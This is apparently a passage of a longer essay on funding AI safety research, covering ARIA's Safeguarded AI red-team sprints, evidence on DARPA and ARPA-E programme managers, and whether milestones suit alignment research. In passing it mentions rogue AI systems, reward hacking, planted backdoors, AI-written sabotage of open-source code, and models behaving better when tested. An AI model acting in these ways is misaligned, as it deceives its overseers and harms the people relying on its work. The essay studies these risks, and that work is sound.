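1. For six weeks, the blue teams build software and prove that it meets a written specification. The red team can watch.
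2. For one week, the red team attacks every system and reports what it tried.
3. In the last week, each blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

ARIA expects a team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. There is time for about seven sprints, so computing could take almost half of a £3 million award.

One of ARIA's examples is a system that manages access to a private network built with WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can discover or connect to parts of the network, and only the parts that the rules allow, even after someone changes the rules or withdraws a device's access. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption and the system that issues identities are secure, so an attacker who broke either could still get in.

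The sprints test work far more often than most of the programmes described so far, but each test is short. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each of its first three rounds. ARIA's red team will have one week to attack the systems of three to five teams, although it can prepare while the systems are being built and use AI to search for weaknesses. Surviving that week is a useful test of a system, but a determined attacker would have more time.

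A sprint is also a weaker test for continued funding than it appears. ARIA approves each new target, but the call sets no score below which a team loses funding. It instead lists factors ARIA will consider, such as how realistic the threat model is and how well the system withstands attack. This flexibility makes sense while AI is improving so quickly, but it also means a team could repeatedly miss its targets and receive easier ones, as happened to some projects at ARPA-E.

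ARIA has tried to avoid producing software that nobody uses. The blue teams own what they build, but they must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its software within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

Adoption may still be slow. In *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter that supports this kind of work, the critic Niplav objects that most open-source projects have human maintainers, who need time to review each change and will need longer if attackers submit subtle AI-written sabotage. The newsletter's usual answer is to prove the changes correct, but it concedes that Niplav has identified a hard social problem. ARIA favours components that owners can add without redesigning their existing systems, which should help, but owners still have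 to decide to install them.

Proofs about code also don't prevent many attacks. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. From this, it values a complete solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. The calculation starts from a European Commission estimate for 2020, so the result is only approximate.

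The call has since become rolling for blue teams, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect gave the next deadline as 31 October 2026. Teams that join late will have fewer sprints, because ARIA has not moved the end date.

### Dalrymple's later account

In a 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple explained why he had given up on international agreement. All his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI and that governments would then require everyone with enough computing power to adopt it or something equivalent.

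Dalrymple thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips ended that hope. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it can't sell them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported on a large Chinese project to build an alternative. Dalrymple argues that if China's leaders believe the project might succeed, they have less reason to accept a slowdown, and that this belief is enough to rule out a deal even if the project fails.

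He also thinks governments and companies see less danger in AI than they did in 2024, and that some would now rather race than slow down, even if everyone else slowed down too. This undermines the argument in his revised first thesis that each of two competitors would choose safe AI as long as the other did. If both prefer racing, a better safety method doesn't change their choice unless it also makes the safe route much more valuable. He still believes the United States and China could agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted users, since each could do that and keep racing.

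The Chinese project can't be why ARIA cancelled the award, because Reuters published its report on the project after ARIA had announced the cancellation. In November ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. It gave up the machine-learning organisation first, and within the next six months it also gave up hope of international agreement.

Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has also fallen, from above 70 per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent now, according to the episode's introduction. For years he had asked each new model questions meant to test its wisdom, and in 2025 the answers started to impress him. He expects some AI systems to go rogue but many more to be well aligned. He thinks the aligned systems could form a coalition against the rogue ones if they could prove things to one another, and he now sees Safeguarded AI's tools as a way for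 them to do so.

This is weak evidence for such a large change. A model trained on human writing could give wise answers and still behave badly when given a task, and Dalrymple admits he can't pass his evidence on to anyone else. However, the programme doesn't depend on his being right, because verified software is useful whether or not most AI turns out to be aligned.

Labenz asked how proofs about small components could make society as a whole safe. Dalrymple replied that the main danger from rogue AI at present is cyberattack, which defenders can in principle prevent completely. For biological threats, he said, engineers could verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks. Both answers are reasonable for dangers that specific equipment can block, but they don't cover an AI system that does harm by persuading people.

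### Did AI supply the missing ability?

ARIA bet that AI companies would produce most of what it had wanted from the machine-learning organisation, including finding proofs and training provably safe controllers.

The bet has succeeded for finding proofs. In a 2025 test cited in ARIA's cybersecurity call, existing models had to write both code and a proof that it was correct for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed to make proofs easy to automate, 44 per cent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 by writing formal proofs in Lean.

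AI can also help verify software that people already use. In SoTA Letters, Ammann gives an example from early 2026. Developers of Lean used general-purpose AI that had no special training in proving theorems to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

The cancelled organisation would have had only two years, 2026 and 2027, to improve on general-purpose models that could already do this and were still getting better. It would also have had to recruit the same kind of researchers as the companies that make those models.

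Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". The zlib theorem, for example, covers only files that zlib itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover what happens when an attacker sends a damaged file that zlib never produced. Someone has to think of the further conditions that a security proof needs.

None of these results shows that AI can train a controller for a physical system and prove that the controller is safe. Two of the theory teams still active in September 2026, at Oxford and Birmingham, work on related certificates. ARIA turned to software, where AI companies' progress helps it most, and postponed work on physical systems, where that progress may help least.

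The cancelled organisation would also have had an independent board, strict security and a duty to serve humanity, which better models from AI companies don't replace. Dalrymple hopes instead that the companies will train their models on ARIA's open-source tools. The models would get better at proofs, which would make the tools more useful, but ARIA would have no say in how the companies used the models.

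### After 2027

The cancellation left the toolkit without a maintainer, because the machine-learning organisation was supposed to take over the code in the programme's last months. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among her unanswered questions, and also asks whether to open another call for applications in 2027. A foundation like seL4's is one possibility, but seL4 already had users and working code when its developers set one up.

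The toolkit may barely be ready by then. Dalrymple told Labenz that ARIA had mostly funded theory and that there was nothing yet for outsiders to try. He expected some useful tools at the end of 2027. Programmers had started on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many agents build them together. It should eventually exchange proofs with Lean.

The theory, a document of several hundred pages defining the modelling language, was due in September 2026. It is unclear whether it appeared on time. ARIA's list of projects that month still described it as an "intended output". Any delay would leave the software teams less time to build tools around the theory.

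ARIA has a second programme in the same field, Scaling Trust, which has almost £50 million to fund secure ways for AI agents to deal with one another on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, including one that hides identifying marks in robots' movements. Two other teams work on theory, one of them on models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. Teams will test their tools against attackers in a competition called the Arena, and new teams can win grants every quarter.

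Scaling Trust overlaps with the coalition that Dalrymple now hopes for, in which AI systems prove things to one another. ARIA has also moved Safeguarded AI into the same opportunity space, Trust Everything, Everywhere, so some of Safeguarded AI's agenda could continue there after 2027. So far, though, no one who led one of Safeguarded AI's 22 theory teams is leading any of Scaling Trust's seven tooling projects.

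## Whether a programme manager can be locked in to a thesis

David Dalrymple wrote the first Safeguarded AI thesis, ran the search for teams, and then decided that the largest award in his plan was no longer worth making. Many managers would find that hard. When an agency hires people for their conviction and lets them write the thesis, pick the teams and judge the results, they have many reasons to keep believing in the thesis.

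### Reasons to hold on

A DARPA office can't start a programme on a subject until it finds a manager who is fully committed to the idea. Many managers arrive with ideas they have championed for years without the money to pursue them. They also set the milestones for their own programmes. The teams they fund have usually written proposals that accept the manager's thesis, so the people who know the work best have little reason to question it.

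Managers seem more flexible before they get approval. Joshua Elliott, who worked in DARPA's Information Innovation Office from 2017 to 2023, said in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that nine times out of ten, new managers change or drop the idea they were hired to pursue. Elliott had pitched AI for scientific modelling, but before he got a large programme on that, he launched one on AI that could coach small teams of people.

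Changing course becomes less attractive as the end of a fixed term approaches. Suppose a manager could replace the current programme with one that produces twice as much each month, but planning it and getting teams under contract would take 14 months, during which nothing useful gets done. Switching would increase total output only if more than 28 months of the term remained.

- With 36 months left, switching gives 22 months of the better programme. That is worth 44 months of the current one, so the manager should switch.
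- With 24 months left, switching gives ten months of the better programme, worth only 20 of the current one. A manager who wants results before leaving will carry on.

Switching to a new programme takes 28 months to break even, so a manager on a three-year term would have to spot the problem within the first eight months to break even before leaving. The agency should still be willing to switch much later than that, because a successor could run the new programme. Managers can also redirect their existing teams, which is quicker than starting again.

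### How managers describe failure

Elliott did redirect one of his programmes. Over four years he had spent $10–12 million on software that used older language-processing methods to analyse documents and map what causes what. When large language models appeared, he "ripped out" that software and replaced it with a language model adapted to the task. The replacement worked just as well on the first attempt, and in some cases a lot better. Elliott considers this a technical failure on his part because, although the idea was reasonable when he pitched it, he had not foreseen how quickly the rest of the field would make the software unnecessary.

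This example shows that a manager can abandon his own work before a successor does. However, he gave up a method and kept the question, and he could see which system answered it better. A manager who begins to doubt that the question matters, or that anyone can answer it, rarely gets such a clear comparison.

DARPA tries to make failure easy to admit. It named Chris Schulz its programme manager of the year for 2011, although both test flights of his hypersonic glider had ended after about nine minutes of a planned 30. By the definition of failure in Ranka (2019), *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, a manager can safely say that a technology didn't work. Saying that the thesis misjudged the problem is less safe, because DARPA does hold that kind of failure against a manager. The agency could make this easier to admit by giving the same prize to someone who closed their own programme early.

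Elliott also regrets taking on too much. He describes things "falling through the cracks" when a manager runs eight programmes and tries to pass fourteen technologies to users. A manager with that many programmes has less at stake in any one thesis, but also less time to notice that it has gone out of date.

### Choosing against the reviewers

The best data on how managers use their freedom come from ARPA-E, which asks outside experts to score every full proposal but lets the manager recommend which to fund. The agency's director nearly always agrees with the manager. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the managers' choices with the scores for 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. Each proposal typically had three reviewers, who rated its potential impact, technical merit, team and management plan from 1 to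 5. ARPA-E funded 31 per cent of the proposals.

Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each programme by average reviewer score to find out which winners a conventional funder would have rejected. If a manager had funded nine proposals, they counted any winner outside the top nine as low-scoring. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent were low-scoring. The figure would have been nearer 69 per cent if managers had ignored the scores completely, so managers often departed from the reviewers' rankings, but not at random.

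Programme managers were especially willing to fund proposals that divided the reviewers. A proposal with scores of 2, 3 and 4 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding than one with three 3s, although this result became statistically insignificant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A more robust finding is that managers favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another had given a low score. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", but Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

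The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on early signs of progress. The estimates in the table control for programme, award size and organisation type. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Result by early 2016 | All projects | Difference for low-scoring projects, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 (−20 to +9) |
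| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 (−20 to +25) |
| Commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company | 32% | +3 (−14 to +20) |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 (−10 to +18) |

The ranges are wide enough to include a substantial advantage or disadvantage. When Goldstein and Kearney classified projects by their lowest score instead of their average, the low-scoring ones were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the reviewers who objected may sometimes have been right. Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have achieved. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

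These results support giving managers discretion, at least for an agency that wants risky projects. They are less informative about lock-in, because the study did not follow managers' opinions over time. A manager who can overlook a critic when choosing a project may find it just as easy to overlook one two years later. In interviews, however, ARPA-E staff said they tried to fund several routes to the same target. One programme on batteries for electric cars supported new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that did not use lithium. The manager therefore did not depend on one method, but every team was still working on batteries.

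### Funding people the manager knows

A manager who came from the field will know many of the applicants. ARPA-E hands a proposal to another manager if there is a conflict of interest, but ordinary familiarity is harder to rule out. Yerger (2024) argues in *A Case Study on DARPA* that short terms can't stop people from backing those they trust. Yerger also notes that from 2001 DARPA gave its main contracts almost exclusively to established companies, with universities and start-ups working under them.

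In the working paper *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Aldo Musacchio and Debarshi Nandy tested for favouritism using data on DARPA's funding from 2012 to 2019, including the managers' career histories. Recipients with a previous professional connection to the manager filed more patents than other recipients, had those patents cited more often by other inventors, and won more Defense Department contracts. Ebrahimi and her co-authors conclude that managers' inside knowledge of a field outweighs any bias towards people they know. They also found that a few large recipients got much of the money, which could leave less for newcomers.

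This is good evidence against the idea that managers simply reward friends. It is weaker evidence that they avoid lock-in, since a well-connected laboratory can keep producing patents within an approach that is about to become obsolete. Some of the later contracts may also have come from the same connections.

According to a slide from a talk on DARPA funding, *Common Misunderstanding*, the same scientists can keep winning without favouritism because DARPA needs results and a team with a good record lowers the risk of getting none. The slide adds that DARPA gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback, which helps sustain suspicions of favouritism. Reputation seems to have mattered less at ARPA-E, where reviewers' scores for a team's qualifications had little or no relationship to whether the programme manager chose it.

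### What the checks can catch

| Check | What it can catch | When | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' reviews | Missed targets | Usually once a year | Targets that no longer matter |
| Outside tests | Results that don't hold up | Once there is something to test | Questions outside the test |
| Rival approaches | A better method | Once the teams have comparable results | An assumption the rivals share |
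| A successor | Any of these, and a mistaken aim | When the manager leaves | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

DARPA formally reviews every programme each year, according to Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (2019). The agency's own directors conduct the reviews, and they have usually run programmes themselves, so they can recognise one that is struggling. But DARPA has no separate evaluation office, and the directors who judge a programme may be the ones who approved it. Directors also differ on whether a manager may change a milestone. Some won't judge a project by its original targets if those proved unrealistic, while others require formal approval for any change. Requiring approval stops a manager from quietly making a test easier, but it also makes it harder to drop a target that has stopped being useful. Directors can also decline to renew a manager's contract after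 the first two years, which is early enough to save most of a programme's budget.

Outside tests depend on who designs them. In Elliott's programme on AI for teams, a separate group designed the experiments and evaluated the results, but he chose that group and decided what the programme was for. Such a test can show that a system works without showing whether a cheaper general tool would work just as well. Running the best outside tool on the same test every year would check for this at little cost. ARIA asked applicants for its machine-learning award to make a similar comparison.

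Ranka advises managers to have one possible solution in mind before they start, so they can estimate the cost, but never to limit a programme to it. Rival teams can then show that the manager's favourite method is not the best. To challenge the aim itself, an agency would need two managers with conflicting theses, and DARPA's culture doesn't encourage them to criticise each other. Yerger suspects that a small agency whose director hires like-minded people will make experts too keen to please their colleagues. Elliott found managers within an office extremely collaborative, and saw competition mainly between offices, when the director made them bid for a single budget. Such bidding gives offices a reason to launch programmes quickly, but not to look for faults in anyone else's.

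A successor can question everything, including the programme's aim. Steve Welby, then deputy director of a DARPA office, says in the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) that new managers are often willing to redirect their predecessors' work, but they don't always do so. Colonel Mike Francis started a DARPA programme on unmanned combat aircraft in 1994, and potential users and contractors helped define the concept over the next four years. The next manager, Larry Birckelbaw, kept the concept and worked out how to implement it, beginning with a one-year competition between four companies. By 2000 the navy also wanted to join. Keeping the concept seems sensible, since Birckelbaw tested competing designs before going further.

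Evidence on successors is also mixed elsewhere. At ARPA-E, a change of manager had no measurable effect on project terminations, and the manager who inherited ARPA's speech programme in the 1970s became its advocate. Departing DARPA managers sometimes recommend their replacements, so a new manager may owe the job to their predecessor.

Welby also says that past investment has no influence on whether DARPA starts another programme in the same area, even under the same manager. An outsider would find this hard to check, because a manager with good reasons to continue and one who can't give up a thesis would both propose another programme.

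All four checks depend on someone who can see the work and is free to object. Project AGILE, ARPA's research for combat operations in Vietnam, lasted more than a decade. Yerger calls it an "unmitigated disaster" and thinks it lasted that long because secrecy protected it from scrutiny. A court convicted its manager, William Godel, of embezzlement.

### Stopping too soon and forgetting

New managers can also do harm by dropping sound work or by losing what their predecessors knew. Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021), in *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, measured the effect of losing expertise by studying the deaths of government officials. They examined 1,750 American research contracts awarded between 2006 and 2012, mostly by the armed services, and used age and salary to identify officials likely to be managers. If the share of those managers who died in the six months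 before an award rose by 1 per cent, patents per contract fell by about 32 per cent. Deaths after the award had a much weaker effect, and deaths of more junior staff had none.

Most of these contracts led to no patents, and the average was 0.13 per contract, so a 32 per cent fall means about four fewer patents for every 100 contracts. A sudden death is also more disruptive than a departure expected for years. Still, the timing suggests that a manager's knowledge is most valuable while the manager is planning the work and choosing the teams. A handover after that point probably does less harm, but the successor inherits the choices that are hardest to reverse.

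DARPA values newcomers' ignorance of past failures, but that ignorance is also a danger. Ranka found that most of the ideas people brought him as new had come up repeatedly. He knew they had fundamental flaws because he had experience that a manager in the first month of the job doesn't have.

An agency could get most of the benefits of both experience and a fresh perspective by recording why projects failed. A new manager who reads that a rocket programme failed because its fuel was too volatile can check whether anyone has since made a safer fuel. Without that explanation, the manager may avoid rockets or repeat the mistake. DARPA usually asks the team for a final report even when it stops a project early, and that report could explain the failure.

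DARPA seems to retain its ways of running programmes better than it retains their findings. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* uses more than fifty interviews to study one DARPA office between 1992 and 2008. Many observers thought that Tony Tether, the director who tightened the agency's milestones, had destroyed what made it special. Fuchs argues that they had overlooked informal practices among the managers, which survived his changes. Less useful habits can also last. Elliott says that DARPA's rules accumulate until they contradict one another and slow everything down, and that it can take decades before someone clears them away. He would like the agency to write down its basic principles and regularly check its rules against them.

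Close management may cause an agency to give up on slow work. Yerger cites a count in which more than 70 per cent of DARPA's most disruptive successes date from before 1972, when managers steered researchers less and Congress oversaw the agency less closely. Yerger warns that this doesn't establish cause, and suggests the urgency of the Cold War may have helped. Older inventions have also had longer to change the world, which may skew the count.

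### The checks on Safeguarded AI

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award after Dalrymple's colleague Ant Rowstron suggested stopping the selection. None of ARIA's scheduled checks led directly to the cancellation. Dalrymple had not let attachment to his thesis blind him to the evidence, but he had not thought of stopping until Rowstron suggested it. Rowstron had not written the plan, and he spoke up before ARIA had committed the £18 million. A year later, a new organisation with staff and a board would have existed, and the same suggestion would have been much harder to make.

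An agency can't rely on a colleague happening to speak up, but before every large award it could require someone outside the programme to argue for stopping the programme. At that point, the manager has done most of the planning but spent little of the money.

ARIA chose an insider, Nora Ammann, to succeed Dalrymple, favouring knowledge of the programme over a new perspective. This was reasonable with about 20 months left, since a newcomer might have spent a third of that time learning the job.

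Ammann rewrote much of the thesis but kept its central idea, that mathematical proof is the right way to make powerful AI safer to use. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, is known for her own work on such proofs. They may well be right, but the people best placed to question the idea have all spent years working on it. The red team's attacks will test whether the proofs hold up, but not whether ARIA should have spent the money on something else. If Ammann serves ARIA's usual three years, her term will last until April 2029, more than a year after the programme ends, so no new programme manager will take over while there is still money to redirect.

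## Whether milestones suit alignment research

A milestone only works if people can agree in advance on what progress would look like. IARPA could compare predictions with events in its forecasting tournament. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, has few tests that clear. Many researchers call the field "preparadigmatic", a term from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

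### Science before its first paradigm

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is an achievement that a whole field accepts as the model for its further work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one of its functions is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes research before a field has a paradigm, using optics as an example. Until the end of the seventeenth century, some writers thought light was particles given off by objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others thought the eye itself sent something out. Each school studied the effects that its own theory explained best. The schools shared no standard methods or phenomena, so each writer started again from the foundations and spent much of their book arguing with the other schools.

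Electrical research in the early eighteenth century similarly had nearly as many theories as important experimenters. One group treated attraction as fundamental and put off studying conduction for as long as it could. Another thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining many known cases of attraction and repulsion. But because they thought of electricity as a fluid, several members of this group tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s they produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, which became the field's first paradigm. The theory still couldn't fully explain why two negatively charged objects repel each other.

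Suppose an agency had funded all these groups in 1740 and required each to explain the known cases of attraction and repulsion within two years. That would have been a reasonable milestone, but the fluid theorists would probably have failed it, and the agency might have cut their funding when they were about to make the most useful discovery.

### Is alignment research at that stage?

Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of goal-directed systems, describes alignment on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* as a field with no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Much of Dovetail's own work is looking for definitions. Ahmed, Birhane, Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, find no agreed meaning even for "value alignment". The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also notes that alignment can refer to different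 targets, and argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment once people use a system in open-ended conditions.

Researchers also disagree about where the wider field of AI safety ends. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes including any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The paper suggests that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition but in practice often treat some of that research as marginal. A funding agency that adopts one side's boundary partly decides which projects can count as progress.

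Even if researchers agreed on definitions, evidence would still be a problem. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure. Showing that a failure is absent takes far more testing. If a model passes 3,000 random tests in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. To be as confident that it fails less than once in a million tries, the tester needs about three million passes in a row. These results hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better because it is being tested.

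Some researchers think parts of the field are more settled than this. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) traces a shared technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted) and supervising systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. Dovetail says researchers generally agree on a cluster of problems, though not on how to approach them.

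The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey goes further in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start because it took nearly all its concepts and methods from neuroscience. Neuroscientists already thought of networks as representing things, and they damaged or stimulated parts of a brain to see what changed, much as interpretability researchers now do with parts of a model.

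Sharkey describes two waves within that paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that individual neurons had meanings people could understand, but they ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts into "features". By 2025 Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis too, because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature and using features for practical tasks had given mixed results.

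Sharkey's argument is convincing about methods but less so about goals. Sharkey admits that neuroscience has not made much progress with the same ideas, and that interpretability could count as preparadigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1 quotes a researcher who said the field was still asking what it means for an AI system to be interpretable. Researchers can share tools without agreeing on how to tell whether a project has succeeded.

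The answer therefore differs from one part of alignment to another. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each part has settled.

| Work | Do researchers share methods? | Can an outsider score a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that software meets a specification | Yes | Yes, once someone has written the specification |
| Finding backdoors that testers planted | Mostly | Yes |
| Resisting attacks | Mostly | Yes, but a new attack can overturn the score |
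| Interpretability | Mostly, for now | Only for particular uses |
| Detecting deception that arose by itself | No | Not yet |
| Deciding what AI should be aligned with | No | No |

### Where the ARPA model fits

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the ARPA model. The research should serve a mission with measurable goals and concern a young technology with a lot of room to improve. Something should also be stopping private companies from doing the work.

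They also want measurable goals to include sub-goals that a manager can track. They doubt that the funding model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to transform understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand it. Alignment as a whole has the same difficulty, since a manager can't measure how aligned an AI model has become or how close a team is to defining harm. Some narrower work is easier to track. For example, a manager can count how many planted backdoors a detector finds, or how many security properties a team has proved.

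Azoulay and colleagues explain the condition about young technology with an S-shaped curve of performance against research effort. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology matures. The ARPA model suits the start of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have explored it. It doesn't suit basic research with no use in mind, or small improvements to technology that already works well.

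Alignment research ranges from basic research to routine product development. Work on what it means for a system to have a goal is close to basic research, while companies already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests as a routine part of making a product. Work on AI tools that write proofs about software is closer to what the ARPA model is for. In the least settled areas, a manager can't draw a performance curve because nobody has agreed on how to measure performance.

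Alignment meets the last condition better. Azoulay and colleagues explain that companies invest too little in research when they can't keep most of its benefits, or when obstacles stop good ideas from reaching the market. They contrast energy, where new technologies need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start, with drugs, where large companies routinely buy promising treatments from start-ups. If research prevents an AI catastrophe, everyone benefits and the company that paid for it keeps little of the gain. Companies already pay for research that makes their products more obedient, because they profit from it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a critic who says that alignment work done for profit often becomes "product development in disguise".

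Companies have little reason to fund independent checking. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but the result makes it unlikely that citing such checks is common, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that do so has an upper end of 28 per cent.

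So there is a stronger case for spending public money on alignment than for managing all of it through milestones.

### What a noisy gate does

A phase gate does harm when its test is a poor guide to which projects are promising. In an example with invented numbers, an agency funds 100 projects without knowing which 20 are promising. With a clear test, it passes 80 per cent of the promising projects and 20 per cent of the weak ones. With a noisy test, it passes 60 per cent and 40 per cent respectively.

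| | Clear test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| Promising projects that pass | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Weak projects that pass | 16 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| All projects that pass | 32 | 44 |
| Share of survivors that are promising | 50% | 27% |

In general, if g is the share of projects that are promising, and a promising project passes with probability a and a weak one with probability b, then:

Share of survivors that are promising = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

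The noisy test raises the share of promising projects only from 20 to 27 per cent, and the agency loses two in five of the promising ones. After three noisy gates, about 46 per cent of the survivors are promising, still a little less than after one clear gate, and the agency has stopped nearly 16 of the 20 promising projects. The three-gate figures assume that each test gives independent information. If every gate repeats the same mistake, a smaller share of the survivors will be promising.

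Nobody has measured how reliable go/no-go decisions at milestones are in alignment research. They are probably less reliable than in energy research, where a team can measure the cost of a battery. Even there, ARPA-E's reviewers predicted poorly which funded projects would do well.

If an agency has no plans for the money it would save by cancelling projects, it should be lenient at early gates in unsettled areas. It can still check things that don't depend on a theory of alignment, such as whether the team did the work and whether someone else has already solved the problem. It can also ask whether the team can now describe a test that its idea might fail. Heilmeier wanted a project's midterm and final exams defined before it started. In a preparadigmatic field, defining them may take the whole first phase, and a team that does so has made real progress.

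### ARIA's terms for theorists

ARIA did something like this for the theorists designing Safeguarded AI's modelling language. Dalrymple planned to fund each of them for one or two initial projects but to hold those choices "lightly". He expected that researchers might sensibly change problems every quarter or even every month. He would judge success largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. The software teams had more ordinary tests. Programmers would have to meet written requirements, and interface designers would need good reviews from users across the programme.

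In the April 2024 call for theorists, which offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, Dalrymple let applicants write their own success criteria, such as proving three properties of a new mathematical construction. He also asked them to state the theorems they hoped to prove and to compare two or three possible approaches, but accepted that their solutions would be tentative. A theorist who found that a problem was badly framed could switch to another after discussing it with him, and so had little reason to defend the original plan.

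ARIA planned to survey the researchers confidentially twice a year about whose results they were using and how well they worked together. It would also consider whether anyone outside the programme was excited about the work. The aim was to estimate each team's "Shapley value", a measure from game theory of how much each member adds to a group. Suppose one team's modelling language is worth 4 alone, another team's proof checker is worth nothing alone, and the two together are worth 10. The language adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. The checker adds nothing if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 3. Nobody can put such numbers on unfinished theory, so ARIA planned to rely on the judgement of the people best placed to use it.

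This suits theory better than a score would, but a group of mathematicians can find each other's results very useful even if none of those results helps make an AI system safe. Members of one of Kuhn's schools also built on one another's work. Dalrymple also wrote that he was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probability or causal reasoning. That is sensible for a team building one language, but it means the survey went mostly to people who had already accepted the programme's approach. The question about outside interest was the best safeguard against this, and ARIA could have given it more weight.

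ARIA still set a date for reviewing the theory work. It planned to decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second phase, at about £1.9 million, a little over half of the first-year maximum. Existing teams would have to apply again alongside newcomers, and the work would shift from exploring many ideas to writing a single definition of the language under one lead author. Giving theorists a year to explore is much less demanding than setting them a numerical target, but a year is short if the field is as unsettled as optics was before Newton.

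### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, funded many separate projects with no common thesis. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total available was £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants in February 2026.

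The projects have little in common. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. If the economists' approach turns out to be useless, that won't affect the other two projects. In Safeguarded AI, all the theorists were contributing to the same language.

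AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that AISI pays grant-funded teams monthly for work already done, provided they report against their milestones. AISI decides how often to monitor each project. Paying this way lets AISI withhold money from a team that isn't doing what it promised, but a team can meet every milestone in a plan that wasn't worth following. No one is responsible for comparing the 60 projects halfway through and moving money to the best ones.

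The most severe cut came before any research began. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, and 500 more for deliverables and a timeline. AISI's timetable, published before it knew how many people would apply, allowed one week to assess these applications. Decisions made this way are likely to be noisy, even with good reviewers. AISI reduced the risk at the next stage by giving each shortlisted team four weeks to improve its proposal with an expert's help. A panel that excluded those experts then assessed the improved proposals.

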